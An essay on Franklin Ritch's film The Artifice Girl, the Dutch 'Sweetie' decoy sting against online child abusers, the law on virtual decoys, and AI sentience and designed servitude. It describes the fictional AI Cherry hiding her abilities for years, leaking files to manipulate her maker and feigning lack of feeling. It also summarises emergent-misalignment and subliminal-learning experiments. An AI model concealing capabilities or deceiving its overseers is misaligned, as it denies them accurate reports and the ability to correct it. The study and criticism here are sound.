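# Franklin Ritch, The Artifice Girl and the ethics of using a possibly sentient AI

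## Franklin Ritch, his film and the real virtual-child sting

Franklin Ritch is an independent filmmaker from Jacksonville, Florida. He wrote, directed and edited *The Artifice Girl* (2022), a science fiction drama about an AI that poses as a child online to catch people who abuse children. He also plays the man who builds the AI. Before the film, he worked in local theatre and made short films. According to *Chatting with local director about his film ‘The Artifice Girl’*, an April 2023 profile by News4JAX, his shorts include *Bedridden*, which played at Fantastic Fest in Texas in 2018, *Still Life* and *Powerful* (both 2019), and *The 27 Deaths* (2021). *Filmmaker Magazine* named him one of its "25 New Faces of Independent Film". At the time of the profile, he was developing a second, more ambitious feature.

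Sources disagree about which film was Ritch's first feature. A podcast listing on Podchaser calls an earlier work, *Teardrop Goodbye*, which he presented at the Jacksonville Film Festival, his "debut feature film". But Ritch told McCormack, in *Filmmaker Interview*, that his team "had never done a feature before" they shot *The Artifice Girl*. Either the earlier film was a short or he does not count it as a feature.

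### How the film came about

Ritch began the script in spring 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He first imagined a large, globe-trotting story, but shelved it for some weeks because he could not see how to make it. He told McCormack that he returned to it once he saw that it could open with three people talking in one room. The budget and the pandemic were also reasons to keep the film small. The finished film has five actors and very few rooms, and nearly everything happens through argument.

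Ritch and his cinematographer, Britt McTammany, shot the first act as a proof of concept with almost no money, then used it to find producers. They filmed the second act six months later and the third six months after that. Ritch had planned the story's long time jumps from the start because he wanted to know what would become of the program fifty years on.

Tatum Matthews, a child actor whom Ritch knew from a Jacksonville stage production, plays Cherry, the AI, which appears as a girl of about eleven. For scenes that show Cherry on a screen, Matthews performed live on a set next door, and a cable carried her picture into the room, as Ritch explained in The Moveable Fest's *Franklin Ritch on Getting at Something Real in “The Artifice Girl”*. The film's subject also raised the problem of Matthews's own consent. In Rue Morgue's *Writer/Director Franklin Ritch Discusses The Premiere Of His Film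 “THE ARTIFICE GIRL”*, Ritch described long discussions to make sure that she was comfortable and understood enough to play the part, without learning things an eleven-year-old does not yet need to know.

In *The Artifice Girl*, two agents of an organisation that hunts online predators interrogate Gareth, a visual effects artist, about a young girl whose pictures they have found on a hard drive. The girl is Cherry, a program Gareth built as a decoy to draw out people who seek to abuse children. The agents take Gareth and Cherry into their work, and over the following decades it emerges that the program has a mind and wishes of its own.

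The film premiered at the Fantasia festival in Montreal on 23 July 2022 and played at South by Southwest in March 2023. McCormack and The Moveable Fest give 27 April 2023 as its general US release date, while other accounts give 1 May.

### Sweetie

Ritch told Rue Morgue that he had read articles "many years ago" about people making "CGI models of children" to entrap predators. He did not name an operation. The best-known one that fits his description was run in 2013 by the Dutch branch of the children's charity Terre des Hommes. It used Sweetie, a computer-generated ten-year-old girl, as a decoy.

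Hans Guyt, who ran the project, explained the reasons for it to Wallis and King (2013) in *Online sex tourism*. Charity staff visiting the Philippines had noticed that child prostitutes were disappearing from view, and found that they now worked in front of webcams for foreign customers. Children who had never been in prostitution were also being drawn in, often by their parents. Police could do little with their usual methods, which rely on a victim, because the children would not come forward or testify against their families, and a live stream leaves no evidence once it stops. Guyt counted six convictions worldwide in seven years.

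So the charity set out to show that investigators could find the customers without waiting for a child to complain. The Amsterdam advertising agency Lemz created the avatar, according to its own award entry, LEMZ (2014). Hopkins's *Virtual 10-year-old catches thousands of alleged pedophiles in digital sting* describes how the makers modelled a face and body, put motion sensors on a real person sitting at a computer, and captured the movements people make while they chat. The operators could then make the avatar type, smile, frown or look to one side with a command. Four researchers posed as the girl and typed her side of the conversation.

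They worked 1,600 hours over ten weeks, or forty hours a week each. According to Guyt, they never solicited anyone. They repeatedly stated the girl's age and asked each person whether he was sure. The avatar stayed clothed throughout. The charity stored the exchanges, including webcam images of the people at the other end.

Identifying them took little skill. Terre des Hommes' *Webcam Child Sex Tourism* (2013), the charity's report on the operation, says that the researchers asked for identifying details under their pretext, a technique it calls "social hacking", and matched the answers with public online databases, without hacking anything.

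In that time 20,172 people from 71 countries approached the researchers, about a dozen for every hour of work. The team identified 1,000 of them, and The Week's *Meet Sweetie* counted 999 men and one woman. Press accounts often confused the two figures. For example, PBS NewsHour's *Computer-generated child used to catch 1,000 online predators* (2013) reported that around 20,000 men made contact and that a thousand of those offered money. According to the charity's report, all 20,172 asked for paid sexual performances, and the thousand were those the researchers managed to identify. The report also states without qualification that all of them committed crimes, a claim that the law in many countries would not support.

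Leiden University's *Virtual girl leads to arrest of online child abusers* greatly overstates how automated the operation was. It says that 15 chatbots were active in chat rooms for ten weeks in 2013, but its next sentence says that four researchers pretended to be the girl. The charity's report confirms that four human researchers worked in 19 public chat rooms and used no chatbots. (Guyt spoke of about 50 rooms.) The chatbots belong to the later version of Sweetie, the subject of the conference that the Leiden page was covering.

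On 4 November 2013, Terre des Hommes handed its files to Interpol in front of the press, though Leiden says the details went to Europol. The resulting arrests are hard to count because national police forces do not routinely report back. Leiden lists arrests in Australia, Belgium, Denmark, Great Britain, the Netherlands and Poland. Lemz gives a longer list in a prize entry, but only three countries appear on both lists. Leiden knew of only one arrest based purely on the chats. In most cases, the file led police to search the suspect's house and arrest him for images they found there.

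The first conviction came in Australia in 2014, when a court sentenced Scott Robert Hansen of Brisbane to two years in prison. He was already a registered sex offender, and he also pleaded guilty to possessing abuse images. Vice reported that a civil rights activist thought the sting went "a step too far" because a private organisation does not work under the prohibitions that bind the police.

### From puppet to chatbot

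Four people could watch 19 chat rooms, but the charity's report cited an FBI estimate that there were 40,000. Terre des Hommes therefore commissioned the Dutch company Tracks Inspector to build Sweetie 2.0, in which a chatbot, rather than researchers, typed the messages. *Open source systems for dialogue systems* (Buwalda, 2017), a bachelor's thesis from an internship at the company, explains unusually plainly how the system works.

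The bot drew its replies from a database of rules that paired expected messages with possible answers. It waited in a chat room and never started a conversation. The system treated anyone who approached the bot as a person of interest, merged users who gave the same email address, and kept the history for a human operator, who could switch off the bot and take over. The bot had three goals: to make clear that the user was talking to a child, to establish whether he wanted sexual contact and would pay for it, and to obtain his contact details. After reaching one goal, it was to steer the conversation towards the others. Another function sent warnings meant to scare people off before they went further.

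The first engine was a commercial customer-service product and suited the task poorly. It repeated itself and lost its place in conversations, and chat rooms banned it. Buwalda helped to replace it with an open-source engine called SuperScript. Much of his thesis concerns how to make a program pass for a ten-year-old through delayed answers, spelling mistakes, a small vocabulary and the occasional wrong reply. He noted that people set on their goal rarely suspected a machine, and that those who did become suspicious sometimes took the bot for an adult posing as a child.

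Terre des Hommes extended the project to Cambodia, Nepal and Kenya, and then gave it up. On its web page about the programme, the charity says it changed course from 2022 because it had concluded that undercover research conflicted with its ethical standards and codes of conduct. It also says the work had concentrated on detecting abusers instead of protecting victims.

### What the law made of a child who does not exist

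The charity had also commissioned lawyers at Leiden and Tilburg to find out whether the method would stand up in court. The resulting book, *Sweetie 2.0* (Koops, Hof and colleagues, 2019), runs to more than 500 pages and compares jurisdictions on three questions: whether sexual interaction with a virtual child is an offence, how criminal procedure applies to investigative software, and whether using such software amounts to entrapment.

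Most countries forbid webcam sex with a minor, but a virtual child is not a minor. Prosecutors therefore have to rely on the law of attempt, where much depends on why the attempt failed. Bart Schermer, one of the Leiden lawyers, compared one kind of failure to a thief reaching into an empty cupboard. The theft is impossible in fact, but he did try to steal. In the other kind, the act could not be the offence in law, whatever the person believed. His colleague Ilina Georgieva found that 13 of the 18 countries they examined could punish the attempt, because the user assumes that the child is real.

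In *Substantive and procedural legislation in the Philippines*, Dizon concluded that most sexual offences against children in the Philippines, where Sweetie was supposed to live, require a real child. That leaves cybersex, attempted cybersex, grooming and luring as the four that could apply. *Sweetie*, a commentary in a University of North Carolina law journal, found the suspects' legal position in the United States uncertain, and added that a group running such a decoy might itself be breaking federal law.

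It is even less settled whether software may do the work of an undercover agent. Police powers belong to officers, who answer for how they use them, and Sweetie 2.0 was a charity's program talking to many people at once. Dizon explains that in Philippine law the procedural question follows from the first one. An investigation needs a crime that has happened, is happening or is about to happen, so the bot could be used only for the four offences that fit it. In an abstract on the University of Oslo's site, the legal scholar Gregor Urbas wrote that such chatbots were arguably "automated surveillance devices" and that their use in collecting evidence was largely untested in court.

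Entrapment means inducing someone to commit an offence that he would not otherwise have committed. Guyt denied it outright, and the lawyers drew up conditions to prevent it. The bot could not approach users, and it could not encourage online sex unless the other person was already soliciting it. These rules are sensible, but a bot that waits for the first message could still entrap someone. It has to steer the conversation to find out whether a man will pay, and whether that counts as encouragement depends on how the script does it. Schermer himself urged caution about luring in Leiden University's *Use of virtual girl 'Sweetie' to fight child abuse problematic* (2016), since "the suspect can have other intentions than the police think".

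Dutch law was among the less accommodating, because courts had held that a suspect was not guilty of grooming if the supposed child was in fact sixteen or older. This made police decoys nearly useless as evidence. A cybercrime bill to close this gap was already before parliament in December 2016, when *Amendement van de leden Tellegen en Van Toorenburg* (2016) proposed that it also cover a "virtual creation" of a minor. The Journal's *Measures to trap suspected paedophiles among far-reaching powers* linked the proposal to Sweetie and reported critics' view that an offence against a virtual character would be hard to prove. The resulting Computer Crime Act III was published in the official gazette on 21 September 2018 and took effect on 1 March 2019. The offence now extends to soliciting anyone who impersonates a minor, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Pioneering Dutch Computer Crime Act III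 entered into force* (2019). NL Times' *Tougher laws on sex crimes, harassment and abuse take effect* (2024) reports that a further reform, in force since 1 July 2024, lets police question or detain a suspect before he makes a concrete proposal to a child.

### Police decoys since 2024

Police forces now use AI for this work, mostly in more modest forms than Sweetie 2.0. In Connecticut, an officer used age-regression software to look like a fourteen-year-old girl, and police arrested a man who allegedly sent explicit messages to the persona. *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* reports that agencies use such images sparingly and value them because they don't require photographs of real children. The method resembles the first Sweetie, in which a person also operated behind an artificial face.

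Axios' *Number of child predator cases stuns investigators* (2026) reported that a sting in Douglas County, Colorado, produced ten criminal cases in two days in April 2026. The authorities there mention undercover decoys and "AI-assisted investigations", but an AI may not have talked to the suspects. They also posted advertisements in the name of fourteen-year-old girls, a more active lure than the one the Leiden lawyers had in mind.

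404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* found that police departments near the Mexican border were also paying the company Massive Blue hundreds of thousands of dollars for AI-generated characters that talk to suspects online. The outlet called the technology unproven and secretive. The targets ranged from violent sex criminals to loosely defined "protesters", so a tool that is easy to defend when it protects children was already aimed at people few would put in the same category as sex criminals.

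### Sweetie and Cherry

The debate over Sweetie was only about the interests of humans. Suspects had a claim to fair treatment, courts needed sound evidence, and real children needed protection. The charity's reason for stopping, that it had put catching abusers ahead of helping victims, was also about what it owed to people. Nobody asked whether Sweetie agreed to the work, and there was no reason to ask, because the first version was a picture that four researchers controlled and the second was a list of expected messages with replies attached.

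Gareth's invention in the film also begins as a puppet and then becomes a chatbot, but it develops further, while its cause remains just as good. Ritch told Rue Morgue that he wanted a problem "that everybody can agree is a problem", so that the dispute could be about method, and about harm to someone whom the well-meaning people in the room had failed to notice. In *The Artifice Girl*, that someone may be Cherry, the decoy. If Cherry is sentient, able to have experiences that feel good or bad, then a sting could be fair to the suspect, useful to the court and protective of children, and still wrong Cherry. Entrapment law would not cover that wrong, because it concerns only what the lure did to the suspect.

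## What the film argues, act by act

The three people who run Cherry, the decoy in *The Artifice Girl*, cannot agree on what Cherry is, and whether a sting can wrong its own decoy depends on that. In a short prologue before their first argument, Deena, the senior of the two agents, is using Siri to send messages. She asks it how she can know whether she is doing the right thing, but it has no answer.

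### Act one: no real child

Deena and her colleague Amos work for ICWL, an international child protection organisation. Gareth comes to see them about a grant, but they interrogate him. According to The Cinemaholic's *The Artifice Girl Ending Explained*, the agents already know that he has used an online alias to help bring about nearly 200 arrests, and they admire his work. But he did it with pictures of a young girl, and if she is real they can arrest him too.

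After Deena turns off the camera in the room, Gareth tells them the girl does not exist. He modelled her from the skull outwards. For three years he moved her himself through motion capture, much as Sweetie's operators did, and then taught the program to hold conversations on its own. Cherry now has one mode for playing the child in chat rooms and another for talking to her administrators, whom she answers in a flat voice.

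Gareth defends her use by its good ends. His argument goes roughly like this:

- Abusers do terrible harm to real children, and Cherry helps to catch them.
- No real child takes part, so the work harms no child.
- Nobody else has a fair complaint, since the people she catches brought it on themselves.
- So it is right to use her.

Deena is quickly persuaded and offers the program whatever it needs. Cherry seems like a real child to Amos, and he wants to know how she feels about the work.

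The weak step in Gareth's argument is from "no child" to "nobody". It requires that Cherry have no interests, meaning that nothing can go well or badly for her. That was plainly true of Sweetie, and in this act it may be true of Cherry, who describes herself as a tool. But Gareth believes it because he built her, and he also admits, in a line Jared Mobarak singles out, "I honestly don't know how I did it." If he can't explain how his program came to do what it does, he has little basis for ruling out that it also came to feel something.

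Amos's worry also has a weakness, because at this point it rests on Cherry's face and voice, and a doll can look like a child. But one version of the worry doesn't depend on Cherry feeling anything. Norton (2023), in *The Artifice Girl Ending Explained*, finds it inconceivable that a robot could give or refuse consent, since it has no real emotions, but still feels that using one with a child's persona crosses a line. Those views are compatible, because people who get used to putting something childlike in front of abusers may become callous, whether or not it minds.

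In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) proposed that designers should build AIs that provoke reactions matching their real moral status, and should avoid building AIs whose moral status is unclear. A decoy can hardly meet the first requirement. Cherry works only if strangers take her for a girl, so she will draw the reactions a girl would draw, whatever her moral status.

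At the end of the act, while the agents confer outside, Cherry tells Gareth that she leaked his files to ICWL herself. According to High On Films' *The Artifice Girl (2023) Movie Ending, Explained*, she had worked out that an investigation would lead the agency to take them both in. Gareth therefore learns early that she can judge people, form a plan and keep it from him, but he goes on calling her a program for decades.

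### Act two: asking Cherry

Fifteen years later the team has grown, and ICWL is voting on the Merger, a deal with Princeton Dynamics to give Cherry a physical body. Someone has voted against it, and Gareth suggests that Cherry search the members' emails to find out who. Amos admits it was him before she can.

Amos believes that some part of Cherry feels, because she makes art and reads and writes poetry, which nobody asked a decoy to do. She has so far dealt with abusers from a distance, and he will not send her to meet them in person unless she agrees. Deena is furious with him at first but comes to agree, arguing from her own work that taking decisions away from children leaves them more exposed to abuse. Gareth holds that Cherry, as a program he designed, does not feel.

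They call Cherry up and ask her. She gives the stock reply that an AI has no feelings. Amos then beats Gareth and breaks his nose. One of Cherry's primary objectives is to protect her administrators, so she drops the pretence to stop the beating. She is far more capable than she has let on and is approaching superintelligence. She says she does not want the body because it would make her more human and open her to fear and vulnerability. Johnston's *The Artifice Girl Finally Gives Us a Non-Alarmist AI Story* quotes her as saying, "Human nature isn't something I aspire to." The team drops the plan. Deena, who has about a year to live, talks with her about dying and urges her to keep doing the things she likes.

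Amos insists on Cherry's consent, but he overrides her choice to keep quiet about herself. He gets his answer by hurting someone she has to protect.

Her confession also proves less than it seems to. Puhr, reviewing the film, asks what would follow if an AI "plays dumb" to avoid scaring people. One consequence is that its denials lose their value. For fifteen years Gareth could cite Cherry's own statement that she felt nothing, and now he can't. But her admission is no more reliable than her denial was. She needed Amos to stop, and telling him what he already believed was a good way to achieve that. Hiding an ability for years takes foresight and a sound grasp of other people, so the concealment is strong evidence of intelligence but much weaker evidence of sentience.

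A deeper problem is that Gareth built Cherry to imitate people. When a person cries or complains, others have good reason to believe the feeling is real, partly because nobody designed the person to produce those signs. Gareth designed Cherry to produce them whether or not she feels anything, so her handlers cannot use them to tell if she does. Eric Schwitzgebel gives this mimicry argument a chapter in his 2026 book draft *AI and Consciousness*, which opens by claiming that experts do not know whether AI systems will be conscious. The argument removes the usual reason for thinking that an imitator has feelings, but it does not show that the imitator has none.

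In act one, Gareth boasts that his program exceeds the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. When Ritch wrote that line, passing the test sounded like a major threshold. In May 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams said on his *Conspicuous Cognition Podcast* that AI systems had clearly passed it and that many people had reacted with indifference.

His co-host, the philosopher Henry Shevlin, had an answer to the mimicry argument. Suppose a stage designer wants the audience to believe in a forest. He paints one, then tries plastic trees, then potted trees, and finally plants the trees in soil. At some point he has built a forest. Similarly, a good enough imitation of a mind might have to be a mind. This is a fair reply, but it works only if the imitator produces the behaviour in something like the way a real mind does. Whether Cherry has a mind or only imitates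 one depends on how she works inside, which Gareth could not explain.

Consent, meaning free and informed agreement by someone able to refuse, is a separate problem. Gareth gave Cherry the objective of catching people who abuse children, and a body would help her do that. If she had said yes to having one, the team would have learnt only that she still had that objective.

Her refusal of the body goes against her objective. Mobarak points out that she understands both how the body would help with the job and what horrors the job would then bring her. A system that pursued only its goal should have accepted, so the refusal is better evidence than the poems that she has a will of her own. It isn't conclusive, because she may have calculated that fear would make her worse at the work, in which case refusing serves the objective after all. She may also have given the answer a frightened child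 would give, which is what Gareth made her to do.

Amos never quite decides what he is defending. If Cherry is a child, her agreement would not be enough, since a young child cannot agree to act as bait. Her agreement might be enough if she is a mind with fifteen years of experience and more than human intelligence, but then her childlike appearance is irrelevant. And if she can refuse a body, she could presumably have refused to work in the chat rooms. The vote does not cover that work, which continues.

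### Act three: removing the objective

Decades later, Gareth, now old and in a wheelchair, collects Amos's ashes from a funeral director and takes them to Cherry's house. Cherry now has the body she turned down in act two. High On Films attributes this to Gareth, against the efforts of Amos and Deena, while The Cinemaholic says only that she went through the Merger at some point. Neither says she agreed to it. If she never did, her refusal only delayed the change.

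Many copies of her now hunt abusers around the world. She cooks for Gareth, plays chess with him and tells him she has taught herself to dance, which irritates him because it has nothing to do with her objective. They start to quarrel when he realises she has gone easy on him in the game. She has found a photograph in a newly digitised federal archive of a girl named Maria Harbough, who has the same face as her.

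Gareth made Cherry in the image of a real girl, Maria, though in act one he had sworn that Cherry was a wholly original model. He and Maria were among the children whom abusers held captive at Clearwater. Maria kept his spirits up, and the two of them planned to become secret agents and catch people like their captors. When the captors learnt that the FBI was coming, they began shooting the children. Maria saved Gareth's life by pushing him to the ground, but she died. He made Cherry to do what Maria had wanted to do.

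Cherry accuses Gareth of lying to her, denying her rights and making her doubt her own mind to spare his guilt. The objective makes her miserable, according to Kinolab's *The Artifice Girl (2023)*, and she wants to choose other things. Gareth then reveals that he carries a software patch, which he had feared he might need before he died, and asks her to show her trust by accepting it. He enters his administrator code, the ISBN of Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, and the patch erases her objective. He tells her that she will outlast the human race. In the last scene she unplugs her cables and dances to a record, and a third urn on the mantelpiece shows that Gareth has died too.

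The argument for releasing Cherry is that nobody should bind a being with interests of her own to an aim she never chose, however good the aim. Cherry has interests of her own, and Gareth chose her aim, so he should release her from it.

But the way Gareth lifts the old objective is hard to reconcile with the argument, because it still governs Cherry when she accepts the patch. If the objective really does settle what she wants, her consent to the patch is worth no more than her consent to the body would have been. It is also hard to see why she would consent, since a system bent on catching abusers would expect to catch fewer without that aim. If she can instead stand back from the objective and resent it, she already had some autonomy, the ability to choose her own aims, and Gareth could have asked her properly.

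Her complaint fits the second reading better. A drinker can crave a drink and also wish he didn't, and Cherry seems to feel similarly about her work. Removing the craving would then be a kind of treatment, and people usually have treatment explained to them first. Gareth asks for trust minutes after she has caught him in a lie he kept up for fifty years. He could have told her exactly what the patch would do, let her examine it, and given her the code to use or not. Instead, he holds the code and could install the patch whatever she said.

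Gareth's patch is partly defensible. Nobody chooses the wants they start out with, and Cherry could not have written her own first objective, so someone else had to change it or give her the means to do so. The patch is one more decision Gareth makes for her, but it is the last one he needs to make, and it answers a complaint she raised herself. These reasons justify it better than her consent does, because her consent was too hurried and too dependent on him to count for much.

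The film leaves two problems in the background. First, the copies keep their objective. If Cherry is miserable because she has a mind like hers and a task like that, many of the copies may be miserable too, and Gareth frees only the one he visits. If the copies feel nothing, the difference between them and Cherry needs explaining. Second, the copies' work spares Gareth a harder choice, because children lose little protection when one of so many units stops. Had Cherry been the only one, freeing her would have left children unprotected, and the argument that good ends justify using her would have applied in full.

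Gareth's choice is also risky. Bradley and Saad (2025) write in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development has to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral concern. Gareth addresses the mistreatment by removing the aim that has directed Cherry, a superintelligent machine, for half a century. He does this alone, in her house, and it turns out well because she is kind.

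### Servants who want to serve

Steve Petersen observes in *Designing People to Serve* that robot stories nearly always mix a fantasy of willing servants with guilt that this would be a new form of slavery. He thinks the guilt is misplaced if the servants truly want to serve. He argues that their makers override no earlier wishes, because the servants did not exist before, and that creating such a being does not harm it, provided its life is worth living. Critics reply that the same reasoning would allow people to engineer eager human servants. Petersen answers that few ethical theories can easily explain why even that would be wrong, and that the available explanations do not apply to robots.

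Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree with Petersen. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, they argue that if an AI deserves as much moral consideration as an ordinary human, its designers should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those they might selfishly impose. Klara, the robot narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, is an example of what they object to. She would gladly give up her life for a modest benefit to the child she serves, and no other choice could make her happier. For Petersen, her contentment is a good reason to think that nobody has wronged her, but by Schwitzgebel and Garza's standard it is part of the wrong, because her makers left her unable to value herself properly.

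Shevlin took up the same dispute in his 2026 essay "The House Elf Problem", which he explained to Williams on the podcast. He starts with soldiers engineered from scratch to be happy in service, an idea most people find disturbing. They may only be disturbed because a caste of human servants would corrupt a free society, so he replaces the soldiers with the house elves of *Harry Potter*, a separate species that nobody could confuse with humans and that loves to serve. He still finds the arrangement wrong, and he does not think that making the servants from silicon instead of flesh would make it right. His reason is that designers who fix a mind's preferences in advance close off most of the ways it might have flourished.

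Williams was not persuaded. He said that an AI designed to serve has no prior psychology to brainwash, and that humans are no worse off for having no interest in countless possible pursuits. Why should human wants be the standard? This seems to me the hardest objection for Shevlin to answer, because missing out on something usually counts as a loss only if someone would have wanted it.

Shevlin allows an exception. In his bunker case, plague survivors live behind a sealed door. Their vaccinated children could safely leave, but opening the door would kill every adult inside, so the adults condition the children never to want to go out. Shevlin thinks this is justifiable only while the adults have no other way to survive and keep looking for one. Gareth could make a similar argument about the early years, when Cherry's work protected children whom nobody else was protecting, but he could not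 claim to have been looking for a way out for her, at least until he wrote the patch.

Cherry is a difficult case for both defenders and critics of designed servitude because she changes. In act two she finds her work rewarding and might pass for one of Petersen's contented servants. By act three she is miserable, and Petersen's defence no longer applies to her. Robert Long, who founded the AI welfare organisation Eleos AI and has discussed willing servitude with 80,000 Hours, argues that human servitude always has to override natural desires through lies, threats or ideology, whereas a fully aligned AI would have no desires that conflict with its work. Cherry does have such desires, because her makers kept making her more human so that she would deceive better. A defender of designed servants can therefore say that Cherry was badly designed and still hold that creating willing servants is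 acceptable in principle.

Some objections would apply even if Cherry had stayed happy. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales, 2024) argues that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants violates their autonomy. *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) argues against programming human-level AI for obedience, but concedes that some possible scenarios favour building it. On either view, Gareth wronged Cherry by giving a mind like hers a fixed purpose, and her later unhappiness only revealed the wrong. The story doesn't settle the disagreement between these views and Petersen's, because it never shows a Cherry who stays content.

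### What the story takes as given

By the last act, the plot makes sense only if Cherry has an inner life. Ritch stipulates that she does, but no event in the story could prove it, because a good enough imitation would also produce the poems, the refusal and the anger. Comsa (2026) argues that nobody can currently settle directly whether AI systems are conscious, since no scientific theory of consciousness is universally accepted. Shevlin put the chance that any frontier system was conscious at between 5 and 10 per cent in May 2026, and Williams put it at 20 per cent.

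The film assumes that Cherry has feelings, but the casting makes this assumption easy to miss. Viewers look for signs of feeling in the face of the human child who plays her, and that child does have feelings. Ritch also assumes that Cherry is telling the truth in act three, that she remains the same person after the patch, and that she will do no harm without her objective. Given these assumptions, the case against Gareth is strong. Someone who doubts that Cherry feels anything can accept every step of that case and still think that he only switched off a setting in a machine.

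## What Ritch says about AI

Shortly before the premiere, Ritch told Kermode in *Mind and matter* (2022) that an AI with trauma of its own "may not be possible in the real world". He considered it a hypothetical worth exploring through fiction.

Ritch's interviews about AI were all part of promoting the film. Kermode, Rue Morgue and Gingold spoke to him around the premiere in summer 2022, but Rue Morgue's interview and Gingold's, *Writer/Director Franklin Ritch On His Fascinating And Haunting THE ARTIFICE GIRL*, were not published until spring 2023. Most of the others date from the weeks around the film's release in April 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. /Film's *The Artifice Girl Is The Only Movie Asking The Right Questions* appeared during that year's Hollywood writers' strike, and The PC Principle's video *interview franklin ritch* came after the strikes. He does not seem to have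 spoken publicly about AI since then, so his remarks predate the systems of 2024 to 2026.

Ritch told Rue Morgue that he had no interest in AI before the script and had never wanted to write science fiction. He was drawn in by a parallel between "the budding adolescence of AI and childhood trauma", which he mentions in nearly every interview. To prepare, he talked to programmers and took an online course in machine learning, though in other interviews he said he took "a couple" or "several". Shortly before the release, he told Meyers in *Writing A Screenplay In Two Days With Franklin Ritch* that he spent about two weeks on research and 48 hours on the first draft. He admitted to McCormack that a real programmer could probably find plenty of holes in it.

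When Meyers called Ritch a "thought leader" on AI and asked where the technology was going, Ritch said he had no idea. In the same weeks, he told Starburst that Cherry does not represent the future of AI, "just this one AI in this one particular story". He also told Dower, in *THE ARTIFICE GIRL*, that he didn't want the film to push a message and hoped it would start a conversation. He was less guarded with /Film, saying that some of what he had imagined now seemed "only months away". But he also joked in that interview that he can barely navigate Instagram, which is a reason not to treat the remark as a forecast.

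He does have opinions about how people should build and treat AI, and he repeats them from one interview to the next.

### A child, not a bogeyman

Ritch told Dower that AI is not inherently good or evil, and that it reflects the people who make it. As he put it to /Film, "what we put in is what we're going to get out". He likes *The Terminator* but disagrees with what he takes to be its argument, that AI will inevitably turn out evil. He told Starburst that he would rather people saw AI as a child than as a bogeyman, because a child can grow up to be whatever it is raised to be. In his view, an AI that a company builds to make money will make money, and one that a criminal builds will do harm.

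Ritch does not always mean the same thing by this. Often he means the purpose someone builds an AI for. With Kermode he meant the AI's surroundings, since an AI placed on a website full of prejudiced people will probably repeat what they say. When he talks about Cherry, he means her maker's character. A well-meaning developer with a good purpose can still train a model on bad text, and the model will learn from it.

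The comparison with a child helps counter the idea that AI must turn out badly. But it also assumes that an AI can be harmed as a child can, which is disputed. And parents know that children do not simply become what they are raised to be.

Neither do language models, as experiments on "emergent misalignment" have shown. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the model became broadly misaligned, giving harmful or hostile answers well beyond coding, and that wrong advice on other subjects had a similar effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small open model gave acceptable answers more than 95 per cent of the time before it was trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, and misaligned answers more than 40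 per cent of the time afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) asked three models 168 questions from outside the training subject, eight times each, and found misalignment rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent after narrow medical, finance and sports training. Ritch is right to the extent that bad material produced bad behaviour, but the behaviour was far broader than the material. Some models trained on bad advice express a wish to take over the world, which nobody taught them. That is hard to reconcile with his remark to /Film that AI will "reflect what we build it to do". The effect is avoidable, though. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), which mixed ordinary chat data into the training, only one of six models became significantly misaligned, at 18 per cent.

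### Gareth and harm without intent

Ritch calls Gareth the film's antagonist. He told McCormack that he disliked the character, even while playing him, and "never wanted to romanticize or validate him". He meant viewers to take Gareth for the hero and then feel increasingly cut off from him. He told Dower that in every sequence a character wants something and Gareth is the obstacle. However, Ritch did not write Gareth as a straw man. He told Kermode that he had given Gareth many of his own negative traits, and told Starburst that every view in the film has some validity, including those he disagrees with.

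"Gareth never meant to be an abuser. No parent ever does," Ritch told Starburst. In Ritch's account, Gareth never actively did anything harmful, but he closed himself off and would not talk about what had happened to him because he feared that healing would weaken his resolve to hunt criminals. As a result, he passed his trauma on to Cherry. Ritch told Dower that trauma is by nature "always a cycle."

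This remark makes Gareth look better than the film does, since he chose to lie to Cherry for fifty years and chose the objective that made her miserable. "No parent ever does" is also too generous, since some parents do mean harm. Ritch is more convincing on the narrower point that Gareth never saw what he was doing as harm, and that his good intentions did not protect Cherry from it.

Models can also pass on traits that nobody meant them to, as Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) describe the experiment in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to the trait. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same model, on the numbers, and it picked owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.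 Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way. This supports Ritch's idea that a maker can hand down something it never mentions, though here one model hands it to another, and a preference for owls is very different from trauma. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model but vanished when they retrained the whole model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the effect also weakened along chains of ten students, each trained on the previous one's numbers. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6 per cent and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. For models, at least, "always a cycle" is therefore too strong.

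Both sets of experiments complicate the slogan "what we put in is what we're going to get out". If "what we put in" means what people knowingly put in, the slogan is false, because someone reading those numbers would have found nothing about owls. If it means everything that goes in, seen or unseen, the slogan may be true, but it gives a developer little to act on. Gisler and colleagues showed how little reading the data can help. They had teacher models paraphrase sentences, and a teacher told to love dolphins raised its student's preference for dolphins by 18 points even when the sentences insulted dolphins. They suggest tracking where training data comes from and testing the model that produced it, which is fairly close to Ritch's advice to look at who is doing the raising.

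### How to solve a problem everyone agrees on

Ritch does not object to stings in themselves. He told Meyers that using AI against traffickers and predators was "the coolest thing in the world", and in his conversation with Kermode he wished the people who do this work Godspeed. He had learnt from his research how heavily the work weighs on them. Letting an AI look at the material instead seemed "genius" to him, until he began to wonder when the AI might become smart enough to suffer from it too.

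Ritch's argument is about method, which he told Rue Morgue was "just as important" as good intentions. He applied the same rule to directing the film, which never shows the abuse, because he thought even depicting it risked romanticising it.

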